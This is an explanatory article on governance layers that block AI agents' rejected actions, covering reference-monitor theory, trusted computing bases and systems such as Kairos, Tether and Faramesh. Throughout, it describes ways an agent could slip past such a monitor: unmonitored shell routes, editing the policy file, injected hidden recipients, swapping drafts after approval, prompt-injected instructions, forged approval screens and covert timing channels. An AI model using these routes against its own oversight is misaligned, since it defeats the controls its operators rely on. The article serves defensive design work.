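# What a governance layer must trust in order to stop rejected actions from executing

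## What does it mean for a governance layer to block an action?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The model takes in text, such as a task, instructions and the results of earlier steps, and produces text that can include requests to send a message, read a file or run a command. Each such request is an action. A governance layer is software that sits between the model and the system that carries out the requests. It checks every proposed action against a set of rules and either allows or rejects it. Its purpose is to prevent rejected actions from having any effect. An effect is a change outside the agent, such as a file written or a message sent.

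Most of the ideas behind such layers are older than language models. In the 1970s, computer security researchers had to let people run their own programs on shared machines that also held other people's secrets, and much of the vocabulary they developed for that problem also applies to governance layers.

### One action, from text to effect

Suppose an office agent has two tools. One sends mail, and the other is a shell, a program that runs typed commands on the computer. The company's only rule for the agent is that it may not send mail to addresses outside the company.

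An employee asks the agent to email the quarter's sales figures to Priya in accounts. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names the mail tool and gives a recipient, a subject and a body. The email is sent only if another program reads this text and runs the tool.

Another program, ordinary software that people wrote, reads the text and parses it, which means that it splits the string into its parts and builds a request the computer can process. The governance layer receives the request and checks it, in this case by comparing the part of the address after the @ sign with the company's own domain. The result is a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the program dispatches the request by calling the mail tool, which holds the password for the company's mail server, and passing on the message. The server delivers the message, and that delivery is the effect.

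Now suppose the model fills in the address of an outside consultant. Parsing goes as before, the address fails the check and the verdict is "reject". The verdict is only a value in memory and can't stop the message by itself. The message stays unsent because the code that calls the mail tool runs only after an "allow", and because no other route leads to the mail server. The shell is an obvious concern, since a typed command could provide such a route. The layer will usually notify the model of the refusal, and the model may then give up, ask the employee or try something else. Saying "the layer blocked it" is therefore a claim about the whole path from text to mail server. The claim rests on five assumptions about that path, ranging from the layer being consulted every time to the message sent being the one approved.

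Some requests will fit neither case. The recipient field might hold two addresses, or a stray character that the parser cannot interpret. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that designers base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that refusal is the default. They reasoned that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves a domain off a list of permitted domains, legitimate mail fails and an employee complains the same day, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden domains lets mail leave the company, and quite possibly nobody notices.

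### Advice and logs

The company could instead have put its rule in the prompt, as a sentence telling the model never to email outsiders. The rule would then be only advice, because the same model that reads it also fills in the recipient field. The model may comply nearly always, but when it doesn't, nothing stops the email from reaching the mail server.

Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction when they defined protection to exclude features that only help to prevent mistakes. They said such features may provide enough control that any breach is probably deliberate, but they thought it wrong to claim that a system with nothing more provides any security. They also accepted that in some applications a code of ethics, administered outside the computer, protects the information well enough. A prompt rule may likewise be enough for an agent that can do little damage, but it doesn't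 block the agent's actions.

A log records actions without stopping them. The company could let all mail go out, record every message and have someone read the record in the morning, but by then the consultant would already have the sales figures. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this approach under the name "compromise recording". Their example was a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get the papers, but the damage to the cabinet alerts the owner. Sometimes that is enough, as when an army learns that the enemy has its plan and can draw up another. They found that computer systems rarely used the approach, because a break-in need not leave physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including the stored records of tampering.

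The three differ in what happens when the model produces the worst text it could. With only a prompt rule, the mail goes out. With only a log, it also goes out, but somebody may find out later. A working blocking layer stops it. In practice the approaches combine well. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, described a guard that allows or cancels each operation and records the event either way. He called the ability to reconstruct who did what "a vital last resort" because any computer system can be compromised from within.

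### The reference monitor

The standard account of what a blocking mechanism needs comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reports the conclusions of an expert panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including people with none, to share one computer. The panel saw the malicious user as the difficulty. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but this user has a legitimate account and can write programs that attack the operating system that is supposed to keep users apart.

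The panel proposed the reference monitor, which can be pictured as enforcing a table of permissions. Each row is a subject (a user or program that acts), and each column is an object (a file, device or program that a subject may try to use). Each entry lists the permitted uses, such as read, write or execute. Whenever a subject tries to use an object, the monitor looks up the entry and enforces it. In the office example, the agent has a row, the mail tool has a column, and the entry where they meet contains the condition about the company's domain.

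Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements this idea. It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that an attacker can alter gives no protection. Every reference must go through it. It must also be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Anderson considered this third requirement as important as the others, because there is no basis for certifying the system as secure unless someone can establish that the mechanism works in all cases.

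Commenting on the second requirement, he argued that any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus, so the other two requirements apply to them as well. If an office exempts the agent's shell because it considers shell commands too varied to check, every program the shell can run in effect becomes part of the office's mail filter.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second requirement into a general design principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured an impenetrable wall around each protected object, with a single guarded door. Complete mediation is mostly about the wall, which gets less attention than the guard but ensures that every access goes through the door.

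Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. If the office agent crashes with six messages in a queue, and the mail tool sends the queue on restart without consulting the layer, mediation is incomplete even though the layer checks every message on an ordinary day. The guard also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering earlier verdicts. If the company sells a subsidiary at noon, the subsidiary's addresses become outside addresses, and a layer that still relies on the morning's approvals will allow mail to them. Saltzer and Schroeder did not present their principles as absolute rules. They saw a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design carefully.

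### The trusted computing base

The check in the mail example depends on an operating system, a processor, and a list of domains that somebody typed in. If any of these fails, the guarantee can fail too. Everything the guarantee depends on in this way is called the trusted computing base, or TCB.

The term "trusted computing base" (TCB) was in print by November 1979. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report from the US government research contractor MITRE, defined it as the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system. Nibaldi treated a TCB as an implementation of Anderson's reference monitor and restated his requirements as completeness, self-protection and verifiability. Her specification did not cover administrative, physical or personnel measures.

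*Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), the standard widely known as the Orange Book, made the term "trusted computing base" (TCB) official. It defines the TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. The Department wanted to grade commercial products whose checking mechanism was too large or complex to meet Anderson's third requirement, so it let the term cover anything from a small kernel to an entire computer system. The standard's list of possible TCBs includes a "front-end security filter", a process that applies a policy to data before releasing it to the outside, similar to a governance layer on outgoing mail.

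The Department of Defense cautioned that when engineers add enforcement to an existing system instead of designing it in, the trusted computing base (TCB) extends over much of the system, and only test results can show how far it deserves trust. The same is presumably true of a governance layer added to an existing agent framework.

Lampson's 1990 definition is the most useful one for finding what belongs in the TCB, because it is based on dependence. He counted a component as trusted if its failure could keep the system from meeting its specification, so whatever a trusted component relies on also belongs to the TCB. Applied to the mail check, this rule brings in the programming language, the operating system and the chip. Lampson reserved the term for hardware and software, but he noted that a system also depends on people, such as the officers who authorise its users. For simplicity, TCB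 here means all the hardware, software and people whose failure could break the guarantee.

The remedy for a large TCB is to move things out of it. In Lampson's example, the software that schedules several lifts and answers calls from every floor can be very complicated. Passengers' lives don't depend on it, because a simple brake that depends on nothing else in the lift stops the lift whenever it exceeds a fixed speed.

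### Trusted and trustworthy

In ordinary English "trusted" is a compliment. In this field it mostly isn't. A trusted component is one that the guarantee depends on, whether or not it deserves that. A trustworthy component is one for which there is good evidence that it does. (The usage was never perfectly tidy. Lampson also called a system trusted when people believe it to be secure.)

Anderson's study describes an operating system that was trusted but not trustworthy. GCOS III ran on the HIS 635, a Honeywell mainframe, and everyone who shared the machine depended on it to protect their data from the other users. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program had to call GCOS III to read or write a file, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended. GCOS III could not serve as a reliable checking mechanism itself either. With its supporting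 software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely, and several successful penetration exercises had shown that it did not resist tampering.

The same gap can appear in one line of a mail filter. A check that accepts any address ending in the company's domain name will also accept addresses at a longer domain that ends in the same letters, which an outsider can register. Fixing the mistake gives people better reasons to rely on the line, but the line is in the TCB both before and after the fix.

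### Threat model, boundary, invariant

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, says that building a secure system starts with defining the threats it should be secure against. A threat model defines these threats by stating what the adversary can and cannot do. The same system can be secure under one threat model and insecure under another. Anderson judged that the systems of the day generally gave limited protection against accidents and that virtually none gave any against deliberate attack. The reference monitor's threat model assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that physical security and communications are adequate, and that the hardware works. For the office agent, a reasonable threat model might assume that the adversary can make the model output any text it is capable of producing, as often as the adversary likes, but has neither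 the administrator's password nor physical access to the server.

The boundary separates the trusted computing base (TCB) from everything else. The Department of Defense equated this boundary with the "security perimeter" described by other writers. In the example, the governance layer and the mail tool with its password are inside the boundary, while the model, its prompt and the documents it reads are outside.

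An invariant is a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach. Lampson's traffic light has the invariant that conflicting directions never have green lights at the same time. The office's invariant could be that the record of delivered mail never contains an outside address. The usual way to prove an invariant is to show that it holds at the start and that no permitted step can break it, so no sequence of steps can either. An invariant is much narrower than what people want from a system. A light that stays red in every direction satisfies Lampson's invariant, but he noted that drivers would lose patience and start to ignore it. A layer that rejects all mail also satisfies the office's invariant, as long as nobody switches the layer off. A layer that satisfies the invariant may still let the agent send Priya the wrong figures.

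### Why the agent stays outside

Anderson's third requirement rules out counting the model among the trusted components, even though a model that never proposed outside mail would need no filter. Nobody can certify a language model, because its output can't be predicted in every case. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and its makers have no complete specification to check it against and no way to test every input. The same prompt can produce different text on different runs, because the software commonly picks each next word partly at random. The agent also reads text from strangers. An incoming mail may tell the recipient to forward the sales figures, and the model may act on it.

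Anderson's panel faced a comparable problem with users who could write any program they liked, and concluded that the defence must reside in whatever controls the execution of those programs. An agent with a shell can also write any program it likes. The panel was thinking of hostile people, and the agent may have no hostile purpose, but a designer can place it outside the TCB without deciding whether it is hostile. Lampson did the same with a purchasing system in which a large and complicated word processor prepares the orders. He kept the word processor out of the TCB, though he did not suspect it of anything, by adding a simple program that displays the finished order and asks the user to confirm it.

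This choice means that the governance layer's guarantee has to hold for every string the model could produce, including strings that have never appeared in testing. The layer also cannot count the agent's claims about its own actions towards its verdict. If the agent adds a note that the consultant's address belongs to a new subsidiary, the layer still has to look up the domain in a list that the agent cannot edit.

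## What exactly can such a layer guarantee, and on what assumptions?

A small mathematical model makes the guarantee exact. Let w be the state of the world outside the agent, including the mail in every inbox and the files on every disk. Let a be an action that the agent proposes, and let exec(w, a) be the state that results from carrying out a in state w. The governance layer computes a verdict from the current state and the proposed action, and the world then changes according to this rule:

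```
step(w, a) = exec(w, a)    if verdict(w, a) = allow
step(w, a) = w             if verdict(w, a) = reject
```

In the office example, an allowed message to Priya changes the state of the world so that she has the message, while a rejected message to the outside consultant leaves that state unchanged.

### A short proof

The layer guarantees that no rejected action executes, whatever the agent proposes. To prove this, we assume that w includes a list of every action that has run so far, and that exec adds each action it carries out to the list. We then need to show that every action on the list received the verdict "allow" just before it ran.

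The claim is an invariant, so we can prove it by induction on the number of proposals. Before the first proposal the list is empty, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after some number of proposals and the agent makes another. If the verdict is "reject", the state does not change, so the list doesn't either. If the verdict is "allow", exec adds one action to the list, which has just received an "allow". The claim still holds in both cases, so it holds after any number of proposals.

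The proof does not depend on how the agent behaves. The agent may plan ahead, react to earlier refusals or follow an attacker's orders, but its proposals still form a sequence, and the claim covers every possible sequence. The claim applies to each proposal separately, though, so if the company buys the consultant's firm in the afternoon, the layer may then allow a message that it rejected in the morning.

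The proof uses no fact about the policy either. It works for a layer that decides each verdict by coin toss, and for one that allows everything, since such a layer never rejects an action that could then execute. The proof is easy because the definition of step already contains the conclusion in its second line, which makes a rejected action change nothing. The proof does not establish whether a real system, with its parsers, queues, files and network connections, behaves like this function.

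### Five assumptions

A real system can differ from the function in several ways, and five assumptions together rule them out. In the mail example, the sales figures can reach the consultant if any one of the five is false.

In the model, the world changes only through step. Mediation is the assumption that every effect that matters in the real system similarly passes through the governance layer. This assumption fails if the office connects the layer to the mail tool but not to the shell, because a shell command can then send the figures without the layer receiving a request to check.

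The function verdict also stays the same throughout, whereas a real layer keeps its rules in files and memory that programs can change. Integrity is the assumption that the agent cannot alter the layer, its rules or its stored state. Suppose every shell command does go through the layer, but the list of company domains is an ordinary file that the policy lets the agent edit. The agent adds the consultant's domain to the file, and its next message to the consultant passes the check.

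In the model, the layer judges the same action that runs, because a appears in both verdict(w, a) and exec(w, a). A real layer judges a description of the action, such as a parsed request, and another program determines what the request does. Translation is the assumption that the description matches what the action would do. For example, an agent might put a line break in an email's subject field, followed by a line that names the consultant as a hidden recipient. If the layer treats all of this as subject text but the mail tool treats the extra line as an instruction, the layer approves a message to Priya and the tool sends it to the consultant as well.

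Decision is the assumption that the layer's code computes the verdict its written policy prescribes. For example, the office's policy might require a rejection whenever the layer cannot look up a domain, but a programmer's mistake could make the code return "allow" if the lookup takes too long. The consultant would then get the figures when a slow network delayed the lookup.

Finally, in the model, the outcome follows the verdict in a single step, but in a real system separate code acts on the verdict, perhaps seconds later. Binding is the assumption that what executes is exactly what the layer approved, and that no rejected action executes. If the layer approves a saved draft and the mail tool rereads the draft before sending it, the agent can change the recipient in between. Binding also fails if a retry routine sends every unsent message, including those the layer rejected.

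Most of these conditions appear in older theory. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) requires that a monitor's input be complete (mediation) and correct (translation), that its state changes follow its definition (decision), that the monitored program be unable to reach the monitor's stored state (integrity), and that the monitor have enough control over the program to stop it (binding). The match with binding is only partial, because the power to stop a program doesn't prevent an action from being swapped between approval and execution.

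### A soundness theorem for agents

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) proved a similar result for a detailed policy language. They focused on penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. An agent doing this work must be able to attack, but only within the terms of the job. In their example, the agent may contact subdomains of example.com, using only GET and HEAD requests, which ask for a page or for information about it. It may make at most 10,000 requests and report only to the dashboard of the operator, who authorises the test and sets its limits.

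A contract in this language sets the permitted targets, the allowed effects, the forbidden effects, the budgets, and where each kind of data may go. The monitor receives an event, which is a structured record of one attempted effect, and lets it through only if it passes all five checks, given the events the monitor has already allowed. Suppose the agent requests a page on a permitted site, and the site redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the first request and rejects the second because the new address is out of scope. The verdict is the same whether the agent followed the redirect by mistake or because of instructions an attacker hid in the page.

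According to the soundness theorem, the events that the monitor approves from any finite sequence of proposed events satisfy the contract. The proof is the same induction as before. A rejection leaves the history unchanged, and an approval adds an event that the monitor has just checked against that history. Because the theorem covers every sequence of proposals, it holds even if the agent is deliberately trying to break the contract. David and colleagues confirmed the theorem for their model with a proof checker, but it applies to a real deployment only under a set of assumptions that the proof checker did not verify.

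The main one is the Effect Observability Assumption: every real effect of the kinds that the contract covers corresponds to an event, and the monitor handles every such event before it executes. David and colleagues also list three obligations for anyone who deploys the system:

- Each effect must produce a correct event record. This is translation.
- Each event must reach the monitor before execution and must be unable to execute after a rejection. This combines mediation with part of binding.
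- The record must include every flow of data that the contract is meant to control. This is translation again, applied to what a message discloses.

They separately assume that the monitor is correct and that nobody has compromised it, which covers decision and integrity.

These obligations affect where the monitor can sit. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so a monitor in the operating system's kernel can read a request's destination but cannot tell a GET request from a POST request, which submits data to the site. A contract that allows only GET and HEAD therefore needs a monitor that inspects requests before they are encrypted, such as a wrapper around the web tool. Somebody also has to convert patterns such as "all subdomains of example.com" into network addresses, which can go out of date when a domain's owner points the domain at a different machine.

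David and colleagues explain why no method can correctly decide, for every tool, whether it is safe to give to an agent without run-time checks. Suppose a tool runs another program and attempts a forbidden effect only if that program finishes. Deciding whether the tool is safe requires deciding whether the program ever finishes, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm solves that in general. A cautious method can still work if it may reject some safe tools. A run-time monitor avoids the difficulty because it only has to check the next event.

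### Which policies a layer can enforce

Some policies are unenforceable even when all five assumptions hold. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would violate the policy. Such a monitor observes only one run of the program, so whether a run complies can't depend on other runs. It can't observe future steps, so it can't allow a violation on the grounds that a later step might make up for it. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Policies that fit these three limits are called safety properties. Schneider concluded that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property.

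One of his enforceable policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce it by running an automaton, a simple machine that is always in some state and may change state with each event. This one needs two states:

| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow; move to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
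| File read | Allow | Reject | Allow |

The automaton tracks only whether the program has read a file. It matches the intended policy only if it treats every way of sending a message as a send. Schneider warned that some of these ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

Schneider's monitor stops the program, whereas a governance layer usually refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Schneider noted that letting monitors notify the program doesn't change which policies they can enforce. Ruling out more behaviour never violates a safety property, so an office can also put two layers in series and enforce both policies.

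"Priya must eventually receive the figures" is not a safety property, because after any finite delay the agent could still send them. A layer can stop the agent from doing other things first, but it can't make the agent send the figures.

The layer cannot guarantee strict secrecy, for a different reason. Suppose the policy is that outsiders can infer nothing about the sales figures from the agent's mail. Whether a message reveals anything about the figures depends on what the agent would have written if they had been different, and the layer can observe only the run that took place. It can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as allowing no mail to outsiders once the agent has opened the figures, but this also blocks harmless messages.

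A monitor with more powers can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed this with edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. An edit automaton can withhold a series of actions while the program continues as if they had succeeded, then release them once the whole series complies. Ligatti and colleagues required a monitor to be sound, meaning its output always complies with the policy, and transparent, meaning it preserves behaviour that already complies.

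One of their policies requires any program that does anything to perform an audit eventually. This is not a safety property, because a run with no audit so far may still include one later. A monitor that can only stop the program must either let unaudited actions through or stop programs that would have performed the audit. An edit automaton withholds every action until the audit and then releases them in order.

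Ligatti and colleagues used email to illustrate the limits of this technique. A monitor cannot simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it and then undo the sending, because no reply will come unless the message is actually sent.

A monitor may also observe actions that it can't prevent, such as the tick of a clock. In 2012, *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguished these from controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, and compared two policies. A ban on logging in for three time units after a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can block logins until enough ticks have passed. A requirement to deliver within three time units of a request is not enforceable, because if three ticks pass without a delivery, the next tick violates the policy, and the monitor can't stop the clock. Blocking the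 request would not be transparent, since the delivery might have come on time.

Both policies are safety properties, so being a safety property is necessary but not sufficient for enforcement, as Schneider had already noted for deadlines. Basin and colleagues found the exact conditions. Every violation must result from a controllable action that no later behaviour can repair. An algorithm must be able to tell whether a finite run could still be part of a compliant one, and the empty run must comply. If a finite-state automaton describes the policy, an algorithm can test whether the policy is enforceable and construct the monitor. For pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack, no algorithm can decide enforceability in general.

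In the office, a layer that checks only the agent's requests can't stop outsiders from writing to the agent, so it can't enforce the policy "no outsider's mail reaches the agent". If it can observe incoming mail, however, it can enforce "after an outsider's mail arrives, the agent sends nothing until an employee has looked at it".

### Holding an effect before release

A layer that has to decide immediately may not have enough information to decide well. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that follows an online guide and installs a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, but an attacker who wrote the guide could use one to steal a secret key. The two cases can look the same when the agent writes the script.

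Their system, Kairos, can release, refuse or defer an effect. It keeps the new script in a copy of the files that only the agent can see, while the agent continues working. If the script later runs and tries to send out the key, the policy refuses that request, and Kairos discards the script because of the attempt.

Whether Kairos can hold an effect depends on what the agent needs next. File changes can wait in the copy, and so can a request that only returns a confirmation, because Kairos gives the agent a stand-in reply. A request for a web page cannot wait, because the agent needs the page, so Kairos has to decide before sending it. The message to Priya could wait, as long as the agent's next step does not depend on her answer. Hempel and colleagues compare Kairos to edit automata, which can also suppress an action and insert it later. The limit that Ligatti and colleagues described for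 email replies still applies.

Kairos runs the agent inside a virtual machine, a software-based computer, and routes the machine's connections to the outside through the monitor. Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees that hold for any agent: every effect that leaves the machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. The third guarantee is the second line of the step function. All three assume that no unmonitored channel exists, that the model's provider doesn't collude with the attacker, and that the host computer and the monitor work correctly.

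None of this guarantees that Kairos releases the right effects. In the Kairos experiments, a separate language model decided what to do with each deferred effect, and an attacker's text can mislead that model too. The model can release only effects that the policy deferred, so it cannot release any that the policy refused.

Hempel and colleagues tested how well these decisions worked on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in applications such as banking and office software. An attacker has planted instructions in some of the content the agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases against an unprotected agent and 2.7% under Kairos. Without attacks, the agent completed 82.7% of its tasks unprotected and 85.1% under Kairos. When they turned every deferral into a refusal, attack success stayed about the same but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks, so the benefit of deferring in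 this experiment was that it kept the agent useful.

Each configuration ran once, and the benchmark simulates its tools, so these runs did not test the virtual machine on which the three guarantees depend. Holding effects also reduced utility on longer tasks. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because later steps depended on effects that Kairos was still holding.

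### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds whether the policy is good or bad. If an administrator adds the consultant's domain to the company's list by mistake, the layer allows the message even though all five assumptions are true. David and colleagues therefore count the contract as part of the TCB.

Some rules are also hard to turn into a check. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, considers an agent that buys supplies for a company. A layer can check whether a supplier is on the approved list, and whether a person has approved a purchase above €5,000, because the relevant facts are available beforehand and the rules need little interpretation. Koch leaves the requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" to system design, audits and human review. Koch presents this as a design method and has not tested it on deployed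 agents.

Permitted actions can also do harm, as when the agent sends Priya the wrong figures. In the model David and colleagues use, an event records where a message goes but not its text, so two messages that differ only in their text can receive the same verdict even if one contains a secret. An agent could also convey information through the timing of permitted requests. A more detailed event record would let a policy catch some of these cases, but the guarantee would then depend on the software that extracts the extra detail.

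A refusal also gives the agent information. In the model, a rejected action leaves the world unchanged, but the agent is not part of w and can remember the refusal. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that what an agent learns from a refusal can influence later actions that the layer permits. The office agent can infer from its rejected message that the consultant's domain is not on the company's list, and mention this in a message to Priya. Silent refusals would make such inferences harder, but Kairos notifies the agent when it refuses a held effect because the agent would otherwise carry on as if the effect had taken place.

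## Which parts of the system have to be trusted?

Each of the five assumptions depends on particular programs, machines and people, which together make up the trusted computing base (TCB). The TCB differs between designs, so this section starts with a real example, Tether, a governance layer for agents that run shell commands. Its developers, who work mainly at Google DeepMind and Google, published a list of what it depends on, which anyone can compare with how the system works.

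### How Tether judges a command

The text of a shell command often doesn't show what the command will do. For example, a command that starts a Python script may contain only the script's name, even if the script deletes or uploads files. Running the command normally would reveal its effects, but too late to prevent them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) deals with this by running each command where its changes are provisional.

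The command runs in a disposable file layer. It can read the machine's real files, but its writes go to a scratch directory. Inside the layer, those writes appear as changes to the real files, which stay unmodified.

Tether records the system calls a command makes as it runs. A program can open a file or a network connection only through a request to the operating system's kernel, which is called a system call. Network traffic goes through a local proxy, which holds each outgoing request until Tether has checked it against the policy, then forwards or drops it.

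A component called Isolate turns this record into a sequence of abstract actions of eleven kinds, including reading a file, copying one file to another and uploading a file. If a process writes to a file after reading one other file, Isolate records a copy. It can't determine whether the written bytes came from the other file, so it treats them as if they did. This caution causes some false alarms. For example, a text search through every folder opens secret files, so Tether blocks later actions as if the agent had read the secrets.

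Finally, a monitor checks the abstract actions against the policy. If it allows all of them, Tether copies the changes from the scratch directory to the real files. If it rejects any, Tether discards the changes. Tether can hold file changes until the monitor decides, but if the monitor rejects an action after the proxy has forwarded a request from the same command, Tether can't take the request back.

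The monitor also stores a label for each file. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, a company's server inventory is labeled "Sensitive" and a status report is labeled "Public". The monitor allows the agent to upload the report to GitHub. It then allows the agent to copy the inventory over the report, but the report's label changes to "Sensitive". When the agent issues an identical upload command, the monitor rejects it.

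### What a fault in each part would do

Sistla and colleagues list eight components in the trusted computing base (TCB): the kernel, the system-call tracer, the driver for the disposable file layer, the network proxy, Isolate's inference code, and three parts of Lean 4. The monitor is written in Lean, a programming language that people can also use to write proofs that a computer checks.

Everything else on the list depends on the kernel. It keeps the command inside its file layer, passes its system calls to the tracer and keeps the monitor's memory separate. A command that exploited a kernel bug might write to the real disk or change the stored labels, so any of the five assumptions could fail. Sistla and colleagues exclude such exploits from their threat model.

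If the tracer missed a command reading the inventory, the report would keep its "Public" label and the upload would go through. Linux has some ways to move data without the usual read and write calls, such as memory that two programs share, and Tether currently blocks access to them. Tracing also stops when the main command finishes, even if a background process it started is still running. Tether pauses such processes and can resume them after an "allow", but it would no longer trace them, so a cautious policy forbids background processes.

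Binding depends on the file-layer driver working correctly. If the driver sent one write to the real file instead of the scratch directory, the change would remain even if Tether rejected the command. Binding also fails on the network if the proxy forwards a request before the verdict, or if a connection can bypass the proxy.

Isolate also relies on the proxy's records for the web address and content of a request, because system calls reveal only the destination's numerical address. When a request names a domain, Isolate records both the domain and the numerical address, so that a false name can't hide the real destination. The prototype decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in its experiments. A version for general use would need a proxy that decrypts all web traffic, and that proxy would handle any password the agent's tools send.

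The translation assumption depends mostly on Isolate's inference code. Linux has many ways to copy a file, and if Isolate doesn't recognise one of them, a copy of a sensitive file can be labelled "Public". An early version overlooked hard links, which give a file a second name, until testers found the gap. Isolate also deliberately skips some system calls, such as those for standard files that every program reads when it starts, so the guarantee depends on skipping them being harmless.

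Lean's proof kernel checks proofs about the policy before anyone uses it. A bug there could let a false proof pass without changing any verdict, and people would then rely on a policy with an undiscovered flaw. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could change a verdict from "reject" to "allow". Sistla and colleagues suggest that busier systems could run a faster version of the monitor written in another language, such as Rust, and test whether the two versions agree. That would add the second version and its compiler to the TCB.

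### Small or incomplete?

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from the company that develops the system of the same name, gives a much shorter list. The system is meant to govern any kind of agent request. It first converts each request into a standard form. This step, called canonicalisation, is intended to stop an agent from avoiding a rule by rewording its request. In the paper's example, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two structured requests with different field names all become the same record, with the operation "deploy", the resource "payments" and the environment "production". An authorisation function then takes this record, the policy and the current state, and returns "permit", "defer" or "deny".

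Fatmi declares a trusted computing base (TCB) for this design that consists of the canonicaliser, the decision engine and an append-only log of decisions. The canonicaliser belongs there because it can do harm by treating two different requests as one. In one of Fatmi's traces, it removes a trailing space from the body of an email. That makes no difference to the email's reader, but on Linux the same file name with and without a trailing space can refer to two different files. If the layer checked one name and the tool opened the other, translation would fail.

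The rest of the list can be tested with Lampson's rule that a component is trusted if its failure could break the guarantee. Fatmi puts tools outside the TCB but assumes that whatever executes the actions obeys the layer's decisions. Faramesh issues a signed permit for each approved action, and the executing software must refuse any request without one. If a programmer leaves that check out of one tool, a rejected action can run there, so the check is part of the TCB by Lampson's rule. Fatmi discloses this dependence as an assumption but does not list it as part of the TCB.

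Fatmi also puts privileged human operators outside the TCB and excludes their misuse of the system from the design's goals. The agent is outside the TCB because the guarantee should hold whatever the agent does, but the guarantee still depends on any operator who can change the policy.

The list is therefore incomplete, and its length is not evidence that the TCB is small. Faramesh also runs on an operating system, and the kernel is by far the largest item on Tether's list. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one machine uses only some of them. Anderson's panel judged the much smaller GCOS III too large to analyse completely. Tether's list covers most of the software that runs while the layer makes a decision, but the TCB it describes would not meet Anderson's third requirement.

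### What such lists leave out

Some specifications treat more of the system as trusted. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out requirements that any vendor's governance layer could meet. Its trusted components include the stored policy and the process of writing it, cryptographic keys, the network, the operating system and the hardware.

The policy is the most important of these additions. Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter Tether's rules, but the rules also have to be right. Their test policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. A language model helped draft it, and the researchers revised it after trying it on recorded agent runs. They also set file labels and permitted destinations for each task from its description. In a company, someone would have to do this for every new kind of task, and a mistake could release data the company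 meant to protect.

Much can depend on the default label. In Tether's test policy, a file that matches none of the labelling rules is "Public". If a secret key is in a file with an unusual name, the agent can upload it, possibly without anyone noticing. Errico instead requires a layer to treat unlabelled data as having the highest sensitivity level in use. This extends Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusal by default to labels. People then have to label many harmless files before the agent can do much.

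Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are easy to overlook because they aren't programs. In the office example, any program that has the mail server's password can send mail without consulting the layer. If the agent's shell can read a file containing that password, mediation fails even though every component of the layer works. Credentials can also allow more than the job needs. Errico gives the example of a calendar tool with administrator rights over a company's entire Google Workspace, which lets an attacker who controls the agent reach the company's mail and documents too. Fatmi proposes issuing a credential only after a "permit" and limiting it to the approved action. This reduces the damage from a stolen credential, but the TCB must then include the service that issues credentials and the key that signs the permits.

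Many layers send difficult cases to a person. In Faramesh, an approval changes the stored state, and the layer then evaluates the action again before it can execute. Anyone who can write to that state can therefore approve actions. The screen that describes the request also has to be accurate. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts so that people agreed to one thing while the agent did another. Even with an accurate screen, a person reviewing hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

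Errico calls human approvers and tools "partially trusted". Under the definition used here, the guarantee either depends on them or it doesn't. A company can still limit how much depends on each approver or tool. For example, an approver who can release only purchases below €5,000 cannot release a larger one by mistake.

A governance layer usually controls only which tool runs and with what parameters, so it has to trust what the tool does once it runs. For example, a mail tool might send a copy of every message to an outside archive because its developer thought that would be useful. If the layer approved a message to Priya, the archive would receive it too. Tether removes part of this dependence by judging a local program by its system calls rather than its description, but it adds the tracer and the inference code to the trusted computing base (TCB). Tracing also stops at the edge of the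 machine, so the layer still has to trust remote services to handle approved requests properly.

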